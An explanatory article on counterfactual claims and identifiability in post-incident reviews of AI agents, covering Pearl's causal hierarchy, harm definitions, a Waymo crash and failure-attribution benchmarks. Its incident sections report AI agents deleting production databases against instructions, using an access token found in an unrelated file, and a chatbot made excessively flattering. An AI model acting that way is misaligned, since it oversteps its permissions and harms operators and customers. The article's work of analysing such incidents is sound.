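# Unidentifiable counterfactuals in post-incident reviews of autonomous AI agents

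## Background: why a complete log can leave the question open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a database client, reads the result and chooses again. When an agent causes harm, the organisation that runs it may hold a post-incident review to establish what happened and what should change. The reviewers will eventually ask whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had worked under a different rule. This question is counterfactual because it concerns events that never took place. Reviewers can answer some counterfactual questions from good records, but others are unidentifiable, meaning that several accounts of cause and effect fit all the available data equally well and imply different answers.

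*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. A real party suffered a real consequence in 184 of them (38%), and in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, warn that these shares describe the collection and not the risk of deploying an agent. The shares depend on which kinds of record the registry includes. Only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The registry also contains no matched systems that ran under other policies, so it cannot show what would have prevented any of the events in it.

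### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent write access to its database and asks it to delete unused tables. The agent deletes a live customer table, though nobody has attacked the system. (In a similar real event in the registry, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.) The reviewers want to know whether an alternative policy, checking with a table's owner before any deletion, would have saved this table. For tasks like this one, the harm rate is 30% under the policy in force and 20% under the alternative. The check can fail because the ownership record may be out of date or the owner may approve the deletion by mistake.

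A policy, here, is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has seen, and the rule may be partly random. "The agent" covers the model, the prompt, the tools and the guards together, so an owner check changes the policy whether an engineer writes it into the prompt or builds it into the delete command. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's observations, actions and tool results in one run. The log is the stored record of one or more trajectories. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a trajectory as

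τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the tool result that came back, and y is a score for the outcome. Behind each action stands everything the model had in front of it at that step, the state sₖ. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in that state, and one of them comes up.

The log records the action the agent took, but not the action it would have taken under a different prompt, or how the table's owner would have answered a question the agent never asked. A complete log, one that records everything that happened, can therefore still lack what the reviewers need. Shah similarly describes a developer who has the full trace after a failure but still does not know which step caused the bad outcome.

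### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He links these to seeing, doing and imagining. A question's level shows what kind of evidence it needs. The levels apply to the invented case as follows.

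| Level | Question about the deletion | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Among the logged runs, how often did a run without an owner check end in the loss of a live table? | Counts from the logs |
| Intervention | If the agent has to check the owner from now on, how often will it still delete a live table? | An experiment, or logs together with causal assumptions |
| Counterfactual | In this run, which had no check and lost the table, would the table have survived with a check? | Knowledge of how chance would have played out under the other action |

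Counts can mislead about the effect of an intervention because something else may influence both the action and the outcome. If the agent already checks owners occasionally, mostly when a table looks risky, the logs could show more losses in runs with a check than in runs without one, even if checking helps. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example with made-up numbers. Of the patients who took a drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug does harm on average, but survival was higher among patients who took it because doctors prescribed it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease had that symptom.

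An experiment removes this problem by assigning the drug at random, which breaks the link between resistance and treatment. Reading a transcript more closely does not remove it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a position paper on explaining agent behaviour, argues that a label a reader assigns to the finished transcript of a single run cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

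But even an experiment cannot show how the subjects who received a drug would have fared without it, as Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics*. In Pearl's example, equal shares of patients die in the treatment and control groups. The drug may have done nothing, or it may have killed many patients who would have lived and saved an equal number who would have died. The deletion case has the same ambiguity. Per hundred tasks, the owner check reduces the number of harmful runs from 30 to 20. It could do this by preventing harm in 10 runs and causing none, or by preventing harm in 25 and causing it in 15 others, because the pause for the lookup gives an idle table time to come into use before the deletion goes through. Both accounts produce the same harm rates, but the check would have prevented harm in a third of the harmful runs on the first account and in five sixths of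 them on the second.

Rerunning software is easier than treating a patient twice, but the second run may differ from the first by chance. Shah notes that the output of models on a provider's servers varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way the servers group requests into batches. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual?* illustrates the problem with a dice game, where a player who wants to work out what would have happened after a different move has to know whether the die would have landed the same way.

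### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Pearl's framework makes "the same roll of the die" precise by giving chance a place in the equations. A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and an unobserved noise term, together with a probability distribution for the noise. The noise stands for everything that affects the variable and that the model leaves out. Pearl's simplest example has two lines:

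x = u_X

y = βx + u_Y

Let x be the number of minutes before somebody notices the deletion and y the number of customer orders the company loses, and suppose β is 200 orders a minute. The noise term u_Y covers everything else that affects the loss, such as the orders that were in the queue when the table disappeared. The equations run only from right to left, so a longer delay causes more lost orders, but adding lost orders to the tally would not lengthen the delay. To represent an intervention, the analyst replaces the equation for x with a fixed number and leaves the equation for y unchanged.

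Now suppose that the staff noticed after 30 minutes and that the company lost 6,500 orders. How many would it have lost if they had noticed after 10? The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The delay accounts for 200 × 30 = 6,000 orders, so u_Y was 500.
2. Change the action. The line for x becomes x = 10.
3. Compute the outcome with the noise from step 1. The result is 200 × 10 + 500 = 2,500 orders.

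The answer is specific to this incident because it uses this incident's value of u_Y, which is 500. A forecast for future incidents with a ten-minute delay would use the average of u_Y instead and would generally give a different number.

Carrying the leftover 500 across is safe only because the noise adds to the effect of the delay. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines this condition for programs that learn to predict the results of actions. Its opening example is a boat in an unseen current, and the question is where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in that same current. The paper contains a proof that a predictor trained only on what actually happened cannot answer this by itself. Reusing the leftover error gives the exact answer when the disturbance adds to the effect of the action, but it can give a wrong answer when the two interact, as with a worn actuator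 whose fault grows with the size of the command.

The loss of a table is a yes-or-no outcome, so subtraction no longer recovers the noise, because many noise values could have led to the same "yes". Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, address this problem in medicine, where they ask whether a patient who died would have lived if the clinicians had acted differently. Their procedure keeps the three steps but works with probabilities. It finds the noise values compatible with the observed history and how likely each one is, replaces the old policy with the new one, and runs all those values through the altered equations. The procedure needs a full structural model, but Oberst and Sontag show that even perfect knowledge of how likely each outcome is after each action does not determine which model is correct. Several models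 match those probabilities but imply different counterfactual outcomes for the same patient.

### Identifiability, and a coin

The formal name for what is missing is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model that fits the available data and the stated assumptions. In Pearl's notation, a quantity Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions when, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy them,

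P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

where P is the distribution of the data that a model generates. This is a different problem from having too few runs. A larger sample narrows the error on a harm rate, but it does nothing for a quantity on which two perfectly fitting models disagree. And it takes only two such models to show that a quantity is not identifiable.

Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent deletes a live table. Under the current policy, the agent deletes it on heads and keeps it on tails. In one model, adding an owner check changes neither outcome. In another, the check reverses them, so the agent keeps the table on heads and deletes it on tails. The models therefore differ on whether the check would have prevented a given deletion. But both give a harm rate of one half under either policy, so the logs would look the same under both models, as would the results of a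 randomised trial with a million runs.

If a run under the policy in force ended with the loss of the table, the coin must have come up heads. The probability that the check would have saved the table is then 0 if the check shares the coin's result and 1 if it reverses that result. Bareinboim and colleagues build the same pair of models around a patient who took a treatment and died, and get the same two answers. The difference matters for blame as well as for engineering. Under the "but for" test in civil cases, as Pearl describes it, a defendant is responsible if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action, and here the same evidence is compatible with either verdict.

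A check that spoils exactly the runs it does not save is far-fetched, and a reviewer may have good reason to rule it out. That reason has to come from knowledge of how the check and the database work, because outcome counts alone can't rule it out. In the deletion case, the rates of 30% and 20% rule out an answer of 0 but still leave a wide range of possible answers.

The coin example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that data from one of the three levels determine all the answers at a higher level. Exceptions occur when chance doesn't affect the outcome. If the owner check stopped every deletion of a live table, the harm rate under the alternative would be 0%, and it would follow that this table would have survived.

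Some researchers dispute that a hidden coin lies behind every chance event. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which some chance is irreducible, so an action not taken has no settled result. If no hidden factor influences the outcome, the owner check in effect gets a new coin toss, and the probability that it would have saved the table is one half. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) applies this view to language models and finds that the distributions at all three levels take the same form, though their meanings differ. That would make a counterfactual about the model's own output easy to compute. But a deletion also depends on the database and on the people who own the tables, where hidden factors are hard to exclude. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further restrictions, models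 with irreducible chance allow exactly the same range of answers as models with hidden coins.

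## Stating the claim precisely enough to test

A reviewer of the deleted customer table might write, "An owner check would have prevented this." That could mean at least three things: that owner checks reduce losses across the company's cleanup tasks, that an agent restarted from the same point would probably leave the table alone, or that this one run would have ended well. Evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another, so reviewers need to pick a meaning before they ask whether the claim is identifiable. Picking a meaning involves five choices.

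1. The alternative policy, in full. "Check with the owner" leaves open whom the agent asks when the ownership record is blank, how long it waits and what it does if nobody replies. The change can also take several forms. Reviewers can replace a single action, so that the agent sends a question instead of the delete command and then carries on as before. They can add a guard, so that the database refuses any deletion without an owner's approval. Or they can substitute another model, which may change every choice in the run. The 20% harm rate belongs to one fully specified check, and a check with a shorter wait would have its own rate.
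2. The departure point, which is the step at which the reviewers imagine the alternative policy taking over. Just before the delete command, the agent has already picked the wrong table. If the alternative takes over while the agent is still listing unused tables, the customer table may never get onto the list.
3. What stays as it was. The user's request, the contents of the database and the other guards normally stay the same up to the departure point. After it, anything that the alternative affects must be free to change. An agent that waits twenty minutes for an owner then acts on a database that is twenty minutes older. The reviewers must also decide whether to hold chance fixed, including the model's random choices and whether the owner happened to be at a desk.
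4. The outcome that counts as harm. Deleting a live table, losing its data for good and losing an hour of orders are different outcomes. A backup can prevent the permanent loss without preventing the deletion. The claim also needs a time limit, because an agent that spares the table on Monday may delete it on Thursday.
5. This run or a class of cases. A claim about a class needs a description of the class. The harm rate over all cleanup tasks will probably differ from the rate over tasks where the ownership record is out of date.

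### Rate, restart and same-run claims

A reviewer can make three kinds of claim, depending on how they treat chance and which cases they consider. A rate claim is that the alternative policy would make the harm less frequent across cases of a stated kind. A restart claim is that the alternative policy would avoid the harm with a stated probability if the run were restarted from the state recorded at the departure point, with new random draws. A same-run claim is that this particular run would have ended without the harm under the alternative policy if its chance events had stayed the same.

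| Kind of claim | "An owner check would have prevented this", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Rate | Over cleanup tasks like this one, an agent that deletes a table only after its recorded owner approves would destroy live tables less often than the present agent does. |
| Restart | If the company restored the agent and the database to their state just before the delete command and switched on the owner check, the customer table would survive the rest of the task in at least nine restarts out of ten. |
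| Same-run | On the day of the incident, with the same owner, the same records and the same luck, the customer table would have survived the task if the agent had needed the owner's approval. |

In symbols, let A be the policy in force and B the owner check, and let Y be 1 if a run destroys a live table and 0 if it does not. C is the class of tasks, s is the recorded state at the departure point, and u stands for all the chance events of this run. The three claims are then

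rate: P(Y_B = 1 | C) < P(Y_A = 1 | C)

restart: P(Y_B = 0 | s) ≥ 0.9

same-run: Y_B(u) = 0

The harm rates of 30% and 20% support the rate claim. They don't give the restart probability, because they average over many tasks in which the agent never came near a live table, whereas in the recorded state it is about to delete one. A reviewer can usually assign only a probability to the same-run claim, because nobody observes u. This is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred under the alternative, given that it did occur under the actual action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) notes that data alone cannot identify this probability, because it combines the outcomes of two incompatible actions.

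If the table would survive every possible restart, and the restart reproduces the recorded state in full, then the table would also have survived this run, so the restart claim implies the same-run claim. If it would survive only nine restarts in ten, the same-run claim no longer follows, because this may have been a run in which the owner would have approved the deletion by mistake. A rate claim can also disagree with a same-run claim, since a check that causes more losses than it prevents could still have saved this table.

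### Which purpose needs which claim

To decide whether to install the owner check, the company needs only a rate claim and an estimate of what the delays will cost. It doesn't need to know whether the check would have saved the customer table.

To diagnose an incident, engineers need restart claims, preferably at several departure points. Suppose that adding an owner check just before the delete command saves the table in half of the restarts, while correcting the list of unused tables earlier in the run saves it in nearly all of them. The engineers would then know to work on the list first.

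Blame depends on whether the operator's policy fell short of what a careful operator would have used, and whether that shortfall changed the outcome this time. People can judge the first from the risks known before the incident. The second is a same-run claim, however much certainty the court or the employer requires. Compensation requires a same-run claim too, because the customers are asking about their own losses. It also requires an amount, which is the loss beyond what they would have suffered anyway.

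The likely mistake is to use evidence about the rate of harm across many runs to support a claim about the one under review. If a check cuts harmful runs from 30 to 20 in a hundred, that is a good reason to install it, but it doesn't by itself justify telling a customer that the check would have saved their data.

### Harm compared with what?

The word "harm" already contains a comparison. On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off overall without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the harm done by action a in context x with outcome y is

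h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

where d is a default action, the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default could have produced, and U is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The formula counts only the cases in which the default would have turned out better, weighted by how much better. A matching formula for benefit counts the cases in which it would have turned out worse.

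Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% recover, but only the second kills patients who would have survived untreated. They make up 10% of all patients, half of the 20% it kills. Richens and colleagues also prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments gain 0.3, which is 0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. The owner check's two harm rates are ambiguous in the same way.

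"Without the action" is too vague to calculate with, which is why the formula needs a default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when the question is the harm done by a drug, and standard clinical practice when it is the harm done by a negligent decision. In the deletion case the default can decide the answer:

- If the default is to delete nothing, the agent harmed the customers, and the same-run claim is easy to establish. The table would have survived unless something else destroyed it.
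- If the default is an agent with an owner check, which still fails in 20% of tasks, the same-run claim is unidentifiable again.
- If the default is a tired administrator who would have deleted the same table, the agent did no harm in this sense.

The reviewers can't determine from the log which default to use, so they have to choose one that suits the purpose of the review and give their reasons.

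Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimising counterfactual harm can lead to circular choices. They invent two trials for latent tuberculosis, one comparing strong antibiotics with no treatment and one comparing weak antibiotics with strong ones. They rank outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cured without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes (rank) | Average rank |
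|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose that doctors switch treatments whenever a patient is at least as likely to do better as to do worse. They will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, because at least half of patients do better, and then from strong to weak antibiotics for the same reason. After both switches, at least two thirds of patients do worse than they would have with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't produce such a cycle. A trial can estimate these averages without any assumption about how one patient would have fared under two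 treatments.

One reply to this is that the switching rule counts how many patients do worse but ignores by how much, while the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. By their theorem, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference between the averages. Here that is zero for every pair, so the circle disappears. The other reply, which works even for a plain count of patients, is to keep one default throughout. Measured against no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off, and weak antibiotics between two thirds and five sixths, so the ranking is consistent.

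However, choosing a different default can reverse the ranking. If strong antibiotics are the default, no treatment leaves at least half of patients worse off and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off, so weak antibiotics now rank at least as high as no treatment. Reviewers who compare several remedies, such as an owner check, a read-only agent and a delayed delete, should therefore name one default and measure every remedy against it. If the purpose is only prevention, reviewers can follow Sawant and Stensrud's sound advice to use averages and need not assess counterfactual harm.

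### The child in Santa Monica

A road accident on 23 January 2026 shows why the choice of comparison matters. At about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing between stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries.

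Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo reported that its "peer-reviewed model" gives an impact speed of about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver in the same scene. The company said the lower speed demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

Waymo did not name the model in its statement. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving car safety, thinks the company's position resembles its NIEON model, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict (*Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran this model and Waymo's system through 16 conflicts they reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona (*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). Waymo's system prevented 12 of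 the collisions and the model driver prevented 10.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON's driver, who is always attentive and perfectly consistent, does not exist in the human population. The model also "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the car under test, they write, so the two can differ only after the conflict has begun. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that the theory behind such models measures response time from when surprising evidence first appears. If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, the model driver was travelling at 17 mph when the child appeared, because that was the car's speed.

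Koopman objects to that starting point and would instead compare the car with a careful and competent driver who sees double-parked cars at school drop-off time and slows down before any child is visible. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of much the same question, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school, including in its speed. Both comparisons could turn out as their proponents expect, because a car can brake faster than any human and still have been going too fast beforehand.

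The choice of outcome also matters. Waymo compared impact speeds; if it had compared whether the child was hit at all, the car and the model driver would have done equally badly. Waymo's statement has the form of a same-run claim, because it gives one result for one event. Holding the child's path fixed is reasonable, because a running child has hardly any time to respond to a car's braking. But reaction times vary even among attentive drivers, and Waymo gave one speed without a range. The simulated Arizona crashes are closer to evidence for a rate claim, but only for conflicts in which someone else's sudden action had actually led to a death.

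The safety board gave no impact speed in its account of 3 March 2026 and had not yet determined a probable cause. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that police had preliminary information that the child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer driver model, ReD, which can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Such a model would allow the earlier departure point that Koopman wants, but Waymo's announcement gave no new figure for Santa Monica.

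### What reviews of software agents claim

Published reviews of software agents tend to leave more of the five choices open. On 26 February 2026 a coding agent destroyed the live database of an online course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who operates the platform, describes the events in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a "state file" listing what exists. The file was missing from Grigorev's new computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. While the agent was cleaning these up, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which put the production system on Terraform's list, and then ran the command that destroys everything listed.

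In the paraphrase of Fortune (2026), Grigorev had removed safety checks that "should have prevented the deletion". Which checks would have done so? The safeguards that Grigorev introduced afterwards amount to several different alternatives:

- A state file in shared storage takes effect before the agent's first command, and would have avoided the duplicates.
- Deletion protection takes effect at the last command. Grigorev notes that somebody can still switch it off from the command line, so the claim depends on whether the agent would have done that.
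- Separate backups leave the deletion as it was and change only how long the data are gone. The cloud provider took 24 hours to restore them.
- Under manual review, Grigorev reads every plan and runs every destructive command in person.

Grigorev saw the agent's message proposing the destroy command and let it go ahead because it looked logical. Anyone who claims that manual review, which looks like the surest of these, would have saved the database in this run has to explain why he would have decided differently. A written plan listing the production database might have been enough, but that is a guess about how he would have reacted, and we can't confirm it from the log.

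Two months later an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the data and their backups in a single call to the hosting company, Railway. The founder of PocketOS wrote that if the company had known what the token could do, "we would never have stored it" (Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). This counterfactual is about what the company did long before the run. Concluding that the database would have survived also requires assuming that the agent would have given up without this token, but an agent that searches unrelated files for credentials might have found another.

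The PocketOS case also shows why the outcome needs a definition. When Crane wrote the post, the newest usable backup was three months old and customers were rebuilding their bookings by hand. Railway later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The restoration avoided most of the harm if harm means permanent loss of the data, but it came too late to prevent a weekend without booking records.

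Amazon made a weaker claim about a December 2025 interruption at its cloud business. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and argued that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool". That would be true even if another tool caused such an outage once in a million uses and Kiro once in ten, so it doesn't show that replacing the agent would have made no difference. An Amazon employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", as The Stack reported. Foreseeability is relevant to blame, but a foreseeable outage might still have happened if the agent had been replaced.

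### From a list of causes to a claim

Reviewers who want a more systematic start can use the framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident along a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. For agents, the chain has three groups of factors:

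- System factors come from development and design: the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. They stand closest to the incident, and the other two groups give rise to them.

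In the deletion case, a reviewer might list a system prompt that never mentions ownership, write access to more tables than the task required, an outdated ownership record, and the agent's mistaken belief that the table was unused. Ezell and colleagues present such factors as hypotheses and link each kind to the records that could test it.

A factor on the list names a problem but no alternative, so it is not yet a counterfactual claim. "Excessive tool access" could mean that the agent should have had no write access, write access only to a test copy, or permission to delete only after an owner's approval, and these three policies may well have different harm rates. A factor also doesn't specify the departure point, which is when the alternative would have taken effect. An agent with read-only access from the start would have worked through the task differently, whereas one that lost write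 access just before the delete command might have looked for another way to finish the job.

Factors can also combine, so a claim needs to state what stays fixed. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI update of April 2025 that made a chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Undoing any one of them might have prevented it, or it might have taken two, so the answer for each change depends on which of the others the reviewers leave in place. In the case of the customer table, if the ownership record was out of date, an owner check might have sent the question to somebody who had left the company. A claim that the check would have saved the table therefore needs to state whether it assumes a correct record.

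## Judging the cause from the transcript alone

A review usually starts with an engineer or another language model reading the transcript of the failed run and naming the step where it went wrong. In most research on this task, the reader has to name the decisive step, which is the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the deletion case, one reader might name the delete command, and another might name the earlier step in which the agent listed the customer table as unused.

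The definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating language-model agents into a dataset called Who&When. In their notation, Z(τ) is 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a step t at which an agent made a mistake, keep everything before it, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and call the resulting trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is decisive if

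Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The log contains the actual run, τ, but not τ⁽ᵗ⁾, the run with step t corrected, because that run never took place. "Step 14 was the decisive error" is therefore a counterfactual claim, although it sounds like a description of the transcript.

It is also incomplete, because the result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the agent's first mistake decisive in almost every run, since a run with no further mistakes will nearly always succeed. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the run instead continues from the corrected step without further adjustment. If someone corrects an agent's list of unused tables, the agent might put the customer table back on it two steps later. This version amounts to a restart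 claim, so the answer should be a probability, but the formula allows only yes or no.

People who judge the cause from a transcript normally don't run the corrected action. In *DeFA* (2026), a model judge reasons from the transcript alone about whether a correct action was feasible at each suspect step and whether it would have turned failure into success. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that a similar method, AgentLocate, is described as having a judge that "does not execute" the counterfactual.

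### How often models find the labelled step

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the Who&When runs. In 2025, three methods of prompting a model to find the cause were compared. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right in 14.2%. On the shorter runs, a model given the whole log at once was worse than random guessing at finding the step.

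Those figures are now out of date. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the 126 Who&When runs produced by automatically assembled teams of agents. Each model received a whole run in one prompt, with every step cut to 1,500 characters, and had one attempt at naming the decisive step. For comparison, *CatchBench* also tested a statistical ranking method that uses features of the run's structure and no language model.

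| Reader | Labelled step ranked first | Labelled step in top three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 75.4% |
| Statistical ranking | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Nova Micro (lowest-scoring model) | 12.7% | 39.7% |
| Random guess | 11.9% | 34.6% |

With only 126 runs, the differences among the four leading models are within sampling error. Outside the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated tests. GPT-4o's best result on the same 126 runs in the original Who&When study was about 25%. General-purpose models have therefore improved a lot, but even the newer models' answers differ from the label about half the time.

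The scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, so they don't show that half the judgments are wrong. Nobody corrected the labelled steps and re-ran the agents to find out whether the experts were right.

### How far human readers agree

The experts had doubts of their own. Zhang and colleagues report that each annotator was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before the group settled on an answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, later went through 29 of the runs again and judged the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

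- In 9 runs the agents had tried several plans in turn, and each plan failed at a different point.
- In 5 runs two agents shared the fault. In one of these, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- In 7 runs Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step.

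GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but they suggest that much of the models' apparent failure comes from the labels.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, built from 220 failed runs. They measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the annotators discussed their choices, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. Chen and colleagues call the agreement on steps moderate to substantial. However, Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67. By that standard, a single reader's choice of step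 is weak evidence.

Agreement was lower still when annotators had no guidance about what to look for. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists recruited through interviews and trial tasks each reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped to cause the failure. They differed in up to about 60% of cases.

### Several steps can each be a valid repair point

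More careful reading would not remove all of this disagreement, because a run often has several steps where a correction would have worked. Suppose the agent relied on an old usage report, listed the customer table for deletion because of it, and then deleted the table without asking anyone. A fresh report, a second look at the list, or a question to the owner might each have saved the table.

A benchmark that allows only one label per run needs a rule for choosing among such steps, and the rules differ:

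- Who&When takes the earliest step that qualifies, which here is the use of the old report.
- DeFA's judge prefers the step that explains the failure most directly. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. The judge chooses step 16.
- TraceElephant takes the step at which failure becomes inevitable, which for the customer table is the delete command. The rule also considers whose job it was to catch a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it two steps later, the label goes to the checking agent's step.

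All three rules are reasonable, but a reviewer who reads a transcript correctly could still name a different step under each one. TraceElephant's rule also requires knowing who was responsible for what, which reviewers have to determine from the system's design or the company's procedures.

In et al. trace much of the disagreement to different ideas of how the task should have gone. An analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will fault a step that seems fine to an analyst who would also accept writing code first. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. They also found that models, when sampled several times, propose many of the same steps as the experts. However, the experts hadn't tested their corrections either, so this overlap shows only that models can reproduce the range of expert opinion.

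Ma and colleagues tested some suspected causes by editing an instruction or plan and letting the system continue from there. In their main experiments, this turned between 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes. They also found runs that several different edits could each repair, which is better evidence for multiple repair points than disagreement between readers. Reviewers can therefore keep every plausible step as a candidate departure point instead of arguing over which one was the real cause.

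### Failures without a decisive step

Other failures have no decisive step at all, at least in the sense of a step that put success out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how common these are. They mainly used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Success depends on the final state of a database, which makes a mechanical check possible:

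1. Apply the correct changes to a fresh copy of the database and record the result as the target.
2. Replay the failed agent's own changes, and after each step ask whether the correct changes would still produce the target.
3. If the answer switches from yes to no, the step where it switches is decisive.

The check replays changes to the database without running the agent again. It found a decisive step in 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task when the run ended.

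Naagarajan and Streif call these 530 failures omissions. The agent stopped too early, often by handing the customer over to a human. The 66 are harmful actions, in which something the agent did made success impossible. A harmful action happens at a particular step, but an omission doesn't, because the agent could have done the missing work at many points. Each run in the benchmark still needs a label, so by convention Naagarajan and Streif label an omission at the step where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end.

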